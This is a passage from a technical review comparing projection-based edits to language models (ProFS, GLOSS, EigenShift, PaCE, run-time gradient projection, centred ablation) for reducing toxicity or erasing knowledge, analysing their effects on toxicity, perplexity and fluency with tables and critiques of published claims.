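PISCES was clearly more specific than ELM in both models. Its lead over RMU was moderate in Gemma and negligible in Llama, where it was far smaller than the margins of error of about five points on similar subjects. PISCES's more consistent advantage was that less of the erased knowledge came back after retraining. Scores for coherent, on-task writing stayed within about 1% of the original in both models.

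Precision depends on the autoencoder having a feature for the subject. PISCES worked best on golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had clear features, and worse on uranium, which didn't. Erasing subjects that needed more features also tended to lower MMLU accuracy more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't compare PISCES with an orthogonal projection, so it isn't known how much of its specificity comes from the finer features.

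*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later retested PISCES and RMU on eight subjects and found that they erased knowledge about equally well. On open-ended questions about the erased subject, Gemma scored 6.5% after PISCES and 8.2% after RMU, while Llama scored 5.3% after PISCES and 4.8% after RMU. A third method, CRISP, erased more from Gemma (2.5%) and about the same amount from Llama (5.5%).

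## Projecting activations at run time instead of editing weights

A weight edit applies to every text the model processes. A developer can instead leave the weights alone and subtract the unwanted component from the model's internal vector each time it produces a token. This takes extra code, but the developer can adjust the strength between requests, turn the subtraction off, or apply it only when the model is about to write something toxic.

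### Finding toxic directions from gradients

ProFS and GLOSS look for directions along which toxic and harmless texts differ. Singh and colleagues object that such a direction may predict toxicity without causing it. They look instead for directions that change the probability of toxic words:

1. Take 2,000 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and let the model continue each one for up to 20 tokens.
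2. Score each continuation with a toxicity classifier, then mask one token at a time and score it again. A token counts as toxic if masking it lowers the score by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. For each toxic token *y*, compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's final vector *h*, and rescale the gradient to length 1.
4. Apply singular value decomposition to the stacked gradients, and make the top *k* right singular vectors the columns of *V*.
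5. During generation, apply the partial projection described earlier, replacing *h* with $h - bPh$.

Varying the cut-off in step 2 between 0.3 and 0.8 made little difference, changing toxicity by at most 0.3 points and perplexity by at most 0.2.

If *E* is the table of output embeddings and the word scores are *Eh*, the gradient in step 3 has the same form as in the comparison of ProFS with DPO:

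$$\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h) = e_y - \bar{e}(h),$$

As before, $\bar{e}(h)$ is the probability-weighted average of all output embeddings, so each gradient points from the words the model predicted towards the toxic word it generated. The labels are based on the whole continuation, but the subspace comes from the embeddings of individual words, so the edit probably works much like a word filter. In one published example, the prompt is a complaint about a television host who is "full of", and the original model adds a swear word. The edited model adds "it" instead, which leaves a milder insult with a toxicity score of 0.0007.

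Singh and colleagues tested the method on four models, choosing the strength *b* separately for each.

| Model | Strength *b* | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.5 | 50.39 → 31.39 | 7.71 → 9.19 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 0.6 | 39.29 → 25.94 | 8.96 → 12.18 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.3 | 50.89 → 36.21 | 13.35 → 15.31 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.1 | 54.25 → 53.93 | 30.01 → 30.16 |

Toxicity fell by 29–38% in the three larger models, and average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests changed by less than half a point. But perplexity rose by 15–36%, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the method works "without increasing perplexity".

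GPT-2 medium may have barely changed because Singh and colleagues set *k* to 1,024 for every model, and GPT-2 medium's vectors have 1,024 coordinates. If *P* is computed from at least 1,024 toxic tokens, it is the identity matrix, so the edit shrinks the whole vector by 10% without removing any particular direction. Singh and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity for this kind of control, but capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle, since ProFS cut toxicity sharply in the same model by removing two directions per layer.

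In the other three models, 1,024 directions are a quarter of the width, whereas ProFS removes ten per layer from its larger models. A subspace that large must contain much more than toxicity. Every gradient includes the term $-\bar{e}(h)$, which depends on the ordinary words the model might have written, so many of the lower-ranked directions probably encode ordinary vocabulary.

### How much strength a model tolerates

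The strength sweep supports this reading. The table shows the effect of projecting the last layer's vector at different strengths, with toxicity measured on continuations of only ten tokens.

| Strength *b* | GPT-J toxicity | GPT-J perplexity | Mistral 7B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 13.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.307 | 15.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.204 | 24.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.062 | 173 | 13.2 |
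| 0.9 | 0.006 | 9,776 | 39.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.003 | 52,032 | 93.9 |

With the projection at full strength, GPT-J predicts text no better than random guessing from its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The subspace evidently holds most of the information the model uses to distinguish words. The near-zero toxicity at that strength is meaningless, because random words are rarely abusive.

For Mistral 7B, Singh and colleagues report that perplexity climbs sharply from about *b* = 0.7. That threshold is an average over layers that differ widely. A full projection raises perplexity only to 9.1 at layer 16 but to 132 at layer 2, so the paper's statement that perplexity stays below 10 at every layer and strength is wrong. At the last layer, where the method normally operates, perplexity is already up 19% at *b* = 0.5 and 71% at 0.7.

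### Which layers to project, and when

When Singh and colleagues projected one layer at a time, the last layer gave the largest reduction in toxicity, and the early and middle layers gave little. By contrast, Duan and colleagues found that GLOSS became less effective when they edited only late layers. The two results are compatible, because editing late blocks leaves in place what earlier blocks added along the toxic directions, while projecting the final vector removes a share of the total, whichever block it came from.

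Singh and colleagues also compared three ways of applying the projection to Mistral 7B.

| Strategy | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 50.39 | 7.71 |
| Last layer only | 31.39 | 9.19 |
| Layers 15–31, at lower strength | 32.73 | 8.49 |
| Last layer, switched on by a classifier | 28.60 | 8.58 |

Spreading the edit over 17 layers roughly halved the rise in perplexity but left slightly more toxicity. The third strategy applies the projection only when a logistic regression on the final vector predicts that the next token will be toxic, so the projection can be stronger. On Mistral 7B, this gating lowered toxicity more than the ungated edit did and harmed fluency less. Gating often reduced toxicity strongly in the other models too, but its effect on perplexity varied more.

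The gate fires on a fair number of harmless tokens. Wikipedia text contains little abuse, so a perfect gate would have left perplexity at about 7.71, but it rose to 8.58. The paper gives neither the gate's error rate nor the strength of the gated edit, but the sweep allows a rough estimate of how often the gate fired. Without a gate, perplexity is 10.5 at a strength of 0.6 and 13.2 at 0.7. If the gated edit used one of these strengths and the affected tokens were typical, the gate fired on about a third of Wikipedia tokens at 0.6 or a fifth at 0.7.

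### What a fixed weight edit can copy

A run-time edit can be folded into a linear layer's weights and bias exactly when it is affine, meaning it multiplies the activation vector by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) uses this condition to identify which run-time edits need no extra computation. Projection at constant strength meets the condition, unlike gated projection.

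Suppose a gate halves the toxic component whenever it exceeds 2.5. A component of 2 stays at 2, and a component of 4 also becomes 2. An affine map that sends both 2 and 4 to 2 must also send their midpoint, 3, to 2. The gated edit sends 3 to 1.5, so no affine map can reproduce it. A developer could approximate a gate inside the model by adding hidden units to a feed-forward block, but this would change the architecture, not just the values in an existing matrix.

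Some edits that adapt to the input can still go into the weights. Zhu and Khalili train a quadratic function *f* to score how strongly a vector expresses a concept, then move the vector along the gradient of *f*. The gradient of a quadratic is affine, so the step can be folded into a neighbouring layer. They prove that, among smooth functions, only polynomials of degree two or less have this property. Orthogonal projection is a special case. If $f(h) = -\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top P h$, the gradient is $-Ph$, and a step of size *b* gives $h - bPh$.

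Another common run-time method adds the same vector to the residual stream for every token. Zhu and Khalili put this offset into the layer's bias. Many newer models have no output biases, so their developers would first have to add one. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) states that such an offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", which is true only if "weights" excludes biases.

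### Is it safer to edit vectors than weights?

Singh and colleagues argue that it is, because linear edits to the final vector form a smaller set than edits to the output embeddings *E*. Any linear change to the vector has an equivalent change to *E*, because $E(I + A) = E + EA$, but most changes to *E* have no equivalent change to the vector. When two methods fit the training data equally well, learning theory gives a tighter bound on the error with new data for the method that chooses from a smaller set.

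The benefit comes from restricting the edit, whether the developer applies it to the vector or to the weights. Mistral 7B's output embeddings contain about 131 million numbers, whereas specifying a 1,024-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space takes only 3.1 million. But the argument compares a restricted edit of the vector with an unrestricted edit of the weights. The equivalent weight edit, $E(I - bP)$, is restricted in exactly the same way. Singh and colleagues also say that a weight edit would have to satisfy many constraints to leave vectors at right angles to the subspace unaffected, but $E(I - bP)$ satisfies them all automatically.

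Run-time projection has a practical advantage in models that use one table for both input and output embeddings, such as GPT-2, because it leaves the input embeddings unchanged. A weight edit can avoid changing them only if the output gets its own table, which adds 51 million parameters in GPT-2 medium, about a seventh of the model's size.

Weight edits can also outperform run-time ones. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start with a direction *v* of the kind that run-time methods add to the stream, scaled here to length 1. They then measure how well the average output of each attention head and each feed-forward hidden unit aligns with *v*. Components with weak alignment stay unchanged. The others, with output weights $W_i$, receive the update

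$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\, v\, \frac{v^\top W_i}{\|v^\top W_i\|},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is positive for components that promote the wanted behaviour and negative for those that oppose it. Setting $\lambda_i = -\|v^\top W_i\|$ would give $-vv^\top W_i$, the ordinary orthogonal projection, so the method amounts to a projection whose strength and sign vary between components.

At equal performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best run-time method in the comparison by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness. This suggests that selecting the right components matters more than where the edit happens. It doesn't show that weights are inherently the better place to intervene, since run-time code could also treat each component differently.

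### EigenShift

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues introduced a weight edit to the output embeddings, called EigenShift, in *Redefining Experts* (2025). They apply singular value decomposition to the output embeddings themselves, $E = U\Sigma V^\top$, which gives a fixed list of perpendicular directions $v_i$ in the space of final vectors. For each direction, they compare the average component of the final vector before toxic and non-toxic tokens:

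$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{toxic}}[v_i \cdot h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{non-toxic}}[v_i \cdot h].$$

They select the *k* directions with the highest $\Delta_i$, multiply the corresponding singular values by a factor $\alpha$ below 1, and rebuild the matrix. If *P* is the projection onto the selected directions, the result is

$$E' = E\,\big(I - (1-\alpha)P\big).$$

This is the same formula as Singh and colleagues' edit, with $b = 1 - \alpha$. The methods differ in where the directions come from. EigenShift can only choose from the singular vectors of *E*, and toxicity need not align with any of them. If toxicity is spread over hundreds of these directions, EigenShift must remove them all, along with any other information they encode. The results for LLaMA-2 7B with $\alpha = 0$ are consistent with this.

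| Directions removed | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.13 | 6.23 |
| 5 | 9.42 | 6.24 |
| 41 | 9.37 | 6.26 |
| 410 | 9.21 | 6.75 |
| 1,024 | 4.71 | 9.84 |

Even the small early drop is doubtful. Reducing five singular values by only 10% gave a toxicity of 9.28%, slightly lower than the result of deleting those five directions. An edit that small should have almost no effect, so the unedited model would probably have scored about 9.3% in this sweep. If so, removing 1,024 directions roughly halved toxicity, somewhat less than the 58% cut that Shaik and colleagues report.

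Singh and colleagues ran EigenShift on their own test and took their value of *k* from it.

| Model | Gradient method: toxicity (%) | Perplexity | EigenShift: toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31.39 | 9.19 | 34.60 | 11.60 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 25.94 | 12.18 | 24.64 | 13.21 |
| GPT-J 6B | 36.21 | 15.31 | 44.82 | 25.54 |

EigenShift produced higher perplexity in all three models and removed less toxicity in two. Since both edits have the same form, the difference must come from the choice of directions and strength. How much fluency suffers also depends on the model. In Shaik and colleagues' own tests, perplexity rose by 58% in LLaMA-2 7B but by only 1.5% in MPT-7B and 4.7% in a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, while toxicity fell by at least half in all three.

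### PaCE: decomposing the vector first

In *PaCE*, which presents an earlier run-time method, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) object that orthogonal projection also removes harmless content. Their example is a vector for "red apple", from which a developer wants to remove "red". Let the direction for "red" be (1, 0) and the one for "apple" be (0.6, 0.8). "Red apple" is then their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Orthogonal projection deletes the first coordinate and leaves (0, 0.8), which has a component of only 0.64 along "apple" instead of 1. A developer who knows both directions can subtract exactly one unit of "red" and keep (0.6, 0.8), the whole of "apple".

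PaCE extends this to a large dictionary of concepts. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 30 sentences for each of 40,000 common words, and used the model's activity on these sentences to find one direction per word. GPT-4 also sorted the concepts into harmless and undesirable ones for each task. When a prompt arrives, PaCE approximates the model's vector *z* as a combination of a few dictionary directions plus a remainder *r*:

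$$z = \sum_i c_i v_i + r.$$

The method then sets the coefficients of undesirable concepts to zero and keeps everything else, including the remainder, which may carry grammar. The set of concepts in the sum changes with the input, so this edit isn't affine and can't be built into fixed weights. In the experiments, the coefficients were computed once per prompt, at the first generated token, and reused for the rest of the answer to save time.

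Luo and colleagues tested PaCE on chat versions of LLaMA-2 with prompts designed to bypass the models' safety training. On prompts about physical harm, the 13B model's safety score was 99.3% with PaCE and 51.4% with orthogonal projection, though the gap was only six points in the 7B model. The 7B model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 43.4% to 37.1% with PaCE and to 34.1% with orthogonal projection. The comparison somewhat favours PaCE, because PaCE removed 50 concepts while the projection removed only the direction for "harmful". Luo and colleagues chose a single direction because projecting out all 50 without the decomposition would have distorted the vectors too much.

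### Data, running cost and installation

| Method | Data | Extra running cost | How to undo it | What the user installs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFS, GLOSS | Usually 500 pairs of texts | None | Restore the original matrices | Edited weights |
| EigenShift | The model's own outputs, labelled by a classifier | None | Restore the original output embeddings | Edited weights |
| Singh and colleagues | 2,000 prompts and a toxicity classifier | About 0.5 milliseconds per token | Switch it off | Projection matrix and code, plus a classifier if gated |
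| PaCE | 1.2 million generated sentences | 45 seconds per response instead of 12 (LLaMA-2 7B) | Switch it off | Concept dictionary and code for 19 layers |

For Mistral 7B, the ungated projection increases the time per token by 3%, from 16.5 to 16.9 milliseconds. Most of the increase is probably overhead from running an extra operation, since the projection takes about 8 million multiplications and the model about 7 billion. Luo and colleagues measured a far larger slowdown with orthogonal projection, which took 144 seconds per response compared with 12 for the unedited model. Projecting out one direction takes only about 8,000 multiplications per layer in a model of this size, so the delay must come from their implementation.

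Installation can be a bigger obstacle than speed. Sun and colleagues point out that fast inference software is usually built for a fixed sequence of operations, so a run-time edit may need extra engineering. Edited weights avoid this problem. If a projection is ungated and has constant strength, the developer can test different strengths at run time and then fold the chosen one into the output embeddings. A gate has to stay in the code, so it has the same weakness as Self-Examination once the weights are public.

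## Where fluency suffers

Projection edits usually make a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text and sometimes ruin its writing. Experiments on ProFS, GLOSS and DAMA suggest several causes, some of which a developer can avoid.

### Deleting the direction of common words

ProFS removes the mean harmless vector from the paired differences so that the edit spares common words. Uppaal and colleagues tested the edit without this step on GPT-2 medium, using 500 pairs.

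| Edit | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| ProFS | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| ProFS without removing the mean | 9.9 | 94.9 |

Toxicity fell to 9.9%, but largely because the model could no longer write coherently. It continued "The quick brown fox" with "urchin (Phacronictes alb", and another sample ended by repeating "c0". One of the three published samples still contained a swear word, so the low score doesn't mean the model had stopped swearing. Perplexity also varied more between random samples of the data, with a standard deviation of 14.5 compared with 0.3 for normal ProFS.

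The factor model behind ProFS suggests why the step matters so much. Each difference between paired vectors contains the term

$$(a_i^{\text{tox}} - a_i^{\text{safe}})\,\mu,$$

which vanishes only if both texts have the same component along the mean $\mu$. If those components are 100 and 95, say, the mismatch is 5, which already outweighs a toxic component of 3. Singular value decomposition ranks directions by size, so $\mu$ can take one of the two places in *V*, and the edit then deletes it in every layer it covers.

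### Removing more directions

Limisiewicz and colleagues varied the number of directions that DAMA removes from LLaMA 7B, doubling it repeatedly from 32 to 1,024, or from 0.8% to 25% of the model's width. Removing more directions weakened both the stereotype and the general preference for "he" but raised perplexity. Editing more layers had the same effects. The published setting of 256 directions in nine layers is a compromise between reducing these biases and keeping perplexity low.

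GLOSS shows the same trade-off. In three sizes of Qwen3, Duan and colleagues varied $\eta$, the share of variance that the toxic subspace must account for. Higher values keep more directions in that subspace, which lowered toxicity further but raised perplexity. Uppaal and colleagues warn that a poor choice of singular vectors can drastically harm a model's abilities.

Some loss of fluency is unavoidable because the directions of a model's many concepts overlap. If the removed directions were random, ProFS would remove an average of 0.24% of an unrelated concept's squared length in Mistral 7B, while DAMA would remove 25% in LLaMA 65B. Concepts closely related to the target lose more. A small edit mainly risks weakening these related concepts, such as informality when the target is toxicity, while an edit that removes hundreds of directions weakens nearly everything the block writes.

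### Editing the wrong layers

Uppaal and colleagues also applied ProFS to different ranges of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers.

| Layers edited | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| 1–10 | 74.6 | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 44.8 | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0 | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| 1–24 | 49.8 | 46.3 |

Editing the first ten layers raised perplexity by 29% and made the model much more toxic. Editing all 24 layers raised perplexity by 56% and left toxicity slightly above its original level, so the early edits cancelled the entire benefit of the later ones. A change in an early layer affects the input of every later layer, and the directions that ProFS finds in early layers seem to have little to do with toxicity.

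In Uppaal and colleagues' results, editing the middle layers gave a better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity than editing the higher layers, although they conclude that editing the higher layers best preserves the model's abilities. Editing layers 10–20 achieved three-quarters of the toxicity reduction of editing layers 15–24, with a quarter of the rise in perplexity. The second range leaves out layers 10–14 and adds layers 21–24. Leaving out layers is unlikely to raise perplexity, so the larger rise probably comes from editing layers 21–24.

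Limisiewicz and colleagues found similar evidence when they applied DAMA to LLaMA 7B, starting at a fixed layer and gradually extending the edit to higher layers. Editing more layers generally reduced bias, but including the last two layers worsened both bias and perplexity. Those two layers slightly counteract the model's bias, so the projection presumably removes this correction.

Editing the last layers may hurt fluency for another reason. The strongest direction that ProFS finds in GPT-2's final layer promotes common words, so subtracting the mean evidently doesn't always remove such directions. No later block can compensate for the loss. Stopping ProFS a few layers before the end would be easy to test.

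In Qwen3-14B, starting GLOSS in the early layers reduced toxicity sharply but severely raised perplexity. Starting between layers 8 and 16 kept the reduction but raised perplexity less. Early edits with ProFS increased toxicity. GLOSS probably avoided this because it doesn't depend on directions found in the early layers.

### The cost of removing random directions

To test whether GLOSS's choice of directions matters, Duan and colleagues replaced the toxic subspace with a random one of the same size, orthogonal to it. In a separate test, they left out the ranking by bad words. The table gives perplexity for both tests, and for GLOSS with 50 pairs of texts instead of 500.

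| Model | Directions in the toxic and random subspaces | Unedited | GLOSS | Random subspace | GLOSS without ranking | GLOSS with 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12 of 2,560 | 11.85 | 14.03 | 14.24 | 14.32 | 16.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 4,096 | 10.60 | 11.38 | 13.83 | 15.24 | 13.20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 of 5,120 | 9.67 | 10.14 | 10.32 | 10.37 | 10.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 4,096 | 9.71 | 11.16 | 12.57 | 12.47 | 12.59 |
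| Gemma 2 9B | 8 of 3,584 | 15.76 | 17.37 | 17.57 | 17.65 | 19.60 |
| GPT-J 6B | 5 of 4,096 | 13.24 | 14.27 | 14.89 | 14.57 | 16.10 |

Removing the random subspace changed the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts by at most 0.014, but it raised perplexity more than GLOSS did in all six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose by 29% with the random subspace removed and 15% with the toxic one removed. The smaller rise for the toxic subspace makes sense, since predicting the text of Wikipedia articles rarely requires the directions that encode swear words.

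The size of the rise is much harder to explain. Seven random directions out of 4,096 should hold about 0.17% of the squared length of a block's output, so the deleted vector would be only about 4% as long as the output. Overlap between concepts can't explain the damage, because an unrelated concept would also lose only 0.17%. Other experiments suggest that far larger edits do little damage. When DAMA removed a quarter of all directions from 20 layers of LLaMA 65B, perplexity rose by 3%, and random deletions in the LEACE experiments did almost no damage.

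The subspace may not have been uniformly random. If Duan and colleagues drew it from the model's own activity, for instance, it could contain directions that the model uses heavily. Alternatively, some part of the editing procedure, such as numerical rounding, may harm the model whichever directions it removes. In that case, part of GLOSS's reduction in fluency would have nothing to do with toxicity and might be avoidable. Repeating the control with several random subspaces, and running the same code with no directions to remove, would help settle the question. Until then, the control is good evidence that removing the toxic directions causes the fall in toxicity, but weak evidence about how much any projection must reduce fluency.

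Leaving out the ranking step raised both toxicity and perplexity in every model. In Llama 3.1, toxicity rose from 0.245 to 0.305. Irrelevant directions probably crowded out toxic ones, since removing extra directions along with all the toxic ones should have lowered toxicity or left it unchanged. The principal component analysis that builds the final subspace favours directions that recur in many layers, whether or not they are toxic.

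The results with 50 pairs fit this explanation. Perplexity was at least as high as with the random subspace in five of the six models, and toxicity fell only slightly, from 0.427 to 0.391 in Llama 3.1. Removing a badly estimated toxic subspace thus reduces fluency about as much as removing a random one, with little benefit.

### When zero is not neutral

Suppose the component along *v* averages 5 in ordinary text and 7 in toxic text. Setting it to zero removes the difference of 2, but also lowers the average in ordinary text by 5, to a value that the later layers may rarely have received in training.

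Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, worked out what this does at the end of a model. They deleted one direction from the final vector *h* at run time in eight instruction-tuned models. Their main experiments concern refusals, but the geometry is the same for any concept. If $\ell(h)$ is the list of word scores, *E* the table of output embeddings and $\gamma$ the learned scales of the final normalisation, the new scores are

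$$\tau\Big[\ell(h) - \sqrt{d}\,\cos(h, v)\;E(\gamma \odot v)\Big].$$

The factor $\tau$ is positive, so it doesn't change which word ranks highest. The vector $E(\gamma \odot v)$ is the same for every input. The deletion therefore always changes the scores of the same words, and the cosine between *h* and *v* determines the size and sign of the change. This formula correctly predicted the first token of the edited model's answer for 96.1% of prompts.

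Final vectors have a large component in common. In the three models where Dang and Ngo measured it, the average vector for ordinary prompts had a cosine of between 0.83 and 0.99 with the average over all prompts. If *v* overlaps with this common direction, its cosine with the final vector of nearly every text is well away from zero, so the edit distorts ordinary answers too. In Gemma 2 9B, the distortion made the model repeat itself endlessly on half of the test prompts.

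The fix is to project the common direction out of *v* before using it. With $\hat\mu$ for the common direction, scaled to length 1, the new direction is

$$v' = \frac{v - (v \cdot \hat\mu)\,\hat\mu}{\|v - (v \cdot \hat\mu)\,\hat\mu\|}.$$

For example, suppose the average ordinary vector is (10, 0) and the average toxic vector is (12, 2). The difference between them points along (0.71, 0.71), and deleting this direction turns the ordinary vector into (5, -5). Deleting the centred direction, (0, 1), instead leaves the ordinary vector at (10, 0) and turns the toxic one into (12, 0).

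Centring cut endless repetition in Gemma 2 9B from 50% of prompts to 1%. Dang and Ngo also counted how often an edit substantially changed the answer to an ordinary request (text similarity to the original below 0.5). Centring reduced this rate by 12 to 40 percentage points in the four models where *v* overlapped most with the common direction, and changed it by at most 5 points in the other four, where the overlap was small.

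An alternative from earlier work keeps *v* but sets the component along it to its average value in ordinary text instead of to zero. In the example, this turns the toxic vector (12, 2) into (10, 0) and leaves the average ordinary vector alone. But it also changes the ordinary vector (12, 0), which centring would leave untouched, to (11, -1). In the three models with the largest overlap, the share of ordinary answers that changed was 39 to 46 percentage points higher with this alternative than with centring.

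Centring closely resembles the removal of the mean in ProFS. For a single direction computed from average vectors, the arithmetic is the same apart from how each method calculates the mean. But the two methods protect different averages. Dang and Ngo edit the whole final vector and centre the direction on that vector's average. ProFS makes its directions orthogonal to the average of a layer's vectors, but edits only what the feed-forward block adds. The block's average output on ordinary text, $\bar y = W\bar a$, can still have a component in the toxic subspace, and the edit then shifts its output on that text by $-P\bar y$ on average. GLOSS offers weaker protection because it removes each layer's mean only from the directions it finds in that layer, but applies the pooled directions in all edited layers.

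A weight edit could avoid this shift with a constant bias:

$$y' = (I - P)\,Wa + P\bar y.$$

The average ordinary output then stays the same, and the block loses only the variation around that average within the subspace. LEACE uses a constant bias for the same purpose. But toxic words keep any support they normally get from the average output. Neither Uppaal and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues tested such a bias, so we don't know how much fluency it would preserve.

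Centring helps only if the behaviour depends on one direction at a few words. Dang and Ngo repeated their experiment with happiness, sadness, anger and fear. Deleting the direction once hardly changed an automatic judge's rating of how emotional the text was. At three times that strength, which reverses the component and doubles it, the centred edit removed 60% of the emotion's words but lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points. It also substantially changed 53–62% of unrelated answers. The direction for anger mainly promoted closing quotation marks, as in shouted dialogue, and deleting it moved the anger into the narration. Hostility without swear words may well behave like these emotions, and a stronger projection would then harm fluency long before it removed the hostility.

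### What perplexity and multiple-choice tests miss

The reported damage from these edits depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Singh and colleagues re-measured ProFS using the edited models its developers had released. The table includes EigenShift for comparison, and accuracy is again the average over seven multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Edit | Perplexity | Change in perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
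|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 7.71 | | 69.6 |
| | ProFS | 8.94 | +16% | 70.1 |
| | EigenShift | 11.60 | +50% | 66.3 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | None | 8.96 | | 68.6 |
| | ProFS | 10.52 | +17% | 69.4 |
| | EigenShift | 13.21 | +47% | 67.2 |
| GPT-J 6B | None | 13.35 | | 55.4 |
| | ProFS | 16.01 | +20% | 55.2 |
| | EigenShift | 25.54 | +91% | 52.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | None | 30.01 | | 43.3 |
| | ProFS | 33.46 | +11% | 43.3 |
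| | EigenShift | 30.02 | 0% | 43.2 |

In the three larger models, ProFS raised perplexity about twice as much as Uppaal and colleagues had reported (7% for both Mistral models and 10% for GPT-J). The reason isn't clear, though the scores of the unedited models also differ slightly between the two studies. Accuracy changed little. In Mistral 7B it rose by half a point, but it had fallen by about a point in the original study, so changes of this size are weak evidence of an edit's effect. Even when EigenShift nearly doubled GPT-J's perplexity, accuracy fell by less than three points.

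Two edits together can raise perplexity by less than the sum of their separate increases. When Singh and colleagues added their run-time projection to the ProFS version of Mistral 7B, toxicity fell from 34.8% to 29.7% and perplexity rose by 0.3. Adding the projection to the unedited model raised perplexity by 1.5. If the projection's strength was the same in both cases, the two edits probably damage many of the same predictions.

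Multiple-choice tests only rank given answers, so they can miss even large changes to a model's writing. Dang and Ngo's uncentred edit substantially changed 88% of Gemma 2 2B's answers to ordinary requests, yet MMLU scores moved by at most 0.7 points in every model they tested. Such changes don't always make the answers worse. When another language model compared the original and edited answers, neither version had a clear advantage in 23 of 24 combinations of model and edit.

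Perplexity is more sensitive, but it also misses some damage. The test supplies the correct preceding text at every step, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so a 7% rise could mean that every token became slightly less likely, or that 99% of tokens were unaffected and the other 1% became about 870 times less likely. A reader would notice the second kind of damage far more.

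The choice of test text also favours ProFS. The method protects the average direction of its harmless training texts, which draw on WikiText-2, and its perplexity test draws on WikiText-2 too. The main evaluations of GLOSS, DAMA and Singh and colleagues' method also measure perplexity on Wikipedia. One of the directions that ProFS removes from GPT-2 carries casual words, which are rare in encyclopaedia articles but common in fiction and conversation. Perplexity on film scripts or chat logs would therefore be a more revealing test.

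Scoring the edited model's own writing avoids some of these problems but creates others. A larger model may rate repetitive text as fluent because repetition is easy to predict. In one published example, Qwen3-8B edited with GLOSS wrote "I'm not interested in your business" four times in a row, and the text scored 0.012 for toxicity. Several of the unedited models also repeated themselves, so individual examples can't show whether the edit caused the repetition. Dang and Ngo instead counted broken answers, which they defined as answers at least 200 bytes long that a standard compression program could shrink to less than a fifth of their length.

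Broken text can also distort harm measurements. Dang and Ngo gave the same 120 broken answers to two widely used harm classifiers. One flagged 1.7% as harmful and the other flagged 98.3%. A toxicity score therefore can't show that an edit worked unless the evaluation also reports how much of the text is broken.

### Long answers, reasoning and code

Few tests require an edited model to write at length. For GLOSS, Duan and colleagues measured only repetition and whether the text stayed on topic. Uppaal and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare whole answers, but mainly for models edited with general preference data instead of toxicity data. One published answer from that comparison breaks off at the length limit after about 80 words. The most demanding writing test so far is probably the 2DAMA experiment, in which models translated single sentences and translation quality fell by 0.9 to 1.6 COMET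 points.

Most tests of reasoning are multiple-choice, including MMLU. DAMA barely changed MMLU scores in LLaMA 7B (30.3% before and 30.8% after), 13B (43.3% and 43.5%) and 30B (55.7% and 56.1%). The 7B result means little because guessing would score 25%. Limisiewicz and colleagues lacked the hardware to run MMLU on the 65B model, whose scores on school science questions had fallen most.

Dang and Ngo tested their edit on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and found no change in accuracy larger than chance would explain. They used only 100 problems, so they could have missed a loss of several points. Their edit also removed only one direction, at the last layer during generation, so the result is weak evidence about projecting ten or more directions out of many layers' weights.

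No published study seems to have tested ProFS, GLOSS or DAMA on writing code, multi-step mathematics or answers of several hundred words. In such tasks, one wrong token can spoil everything that follows. An edit that caused one fatal error per 10,000 tokens would hardly affect perplexity, but it would ruin about 10% of 1,000-token answers and 63% of 10,000-token answers.

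## What remains after the projection

Projection makes toxic text rarer but doesn't eliminate it. On the hard subset of RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 medium keeps 56% of its original toxicity score after ProFS, while Qwen3-8B keeps 56% and Llama 3.1 8B keeps 57% after GLOSS. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* sets a much stricter standard for erasing knowledge. The edited model should answer questions about the erased subject no better than chance, and the edit should withstand retraining and prompts designed to get around it.

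In Duan and colleagues' published examples, every continuation scored either below 0.18 or above 0.85, so an average of 0.25 probably means that about a quarter of continuations are toxic. If every attempt carried that risk, a user who generated ten continuations would have a 94% chance of getting at least one toxic one. At the original average of about 0.45, the chance would be 99.7%. The edit is therefore useful for people who want harmless text but barely hinders anyone who keeps trying to get abuse.

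### Parts of the model outside the edit

Toxicity can still enter the residual stream through attention, which ProFS and GLOSS leave unchanged. Toxification Reversal, which intervenes only in attention heads, cut GPT-2's toxicity almost as much as ProFS did, so much of that toxicity probably comes through attention.

Both methods also skip the earliest feed-forward blocks, and editing those can severely damage fluency. *GloSS over Toxicity* reports that Mistral 7B has a perplexity of 9.7 when the edit starts at layer 3 and 231.7 when it starts at layer 2. A developer therefore can't remove the remaining toxicity by editing every layer.

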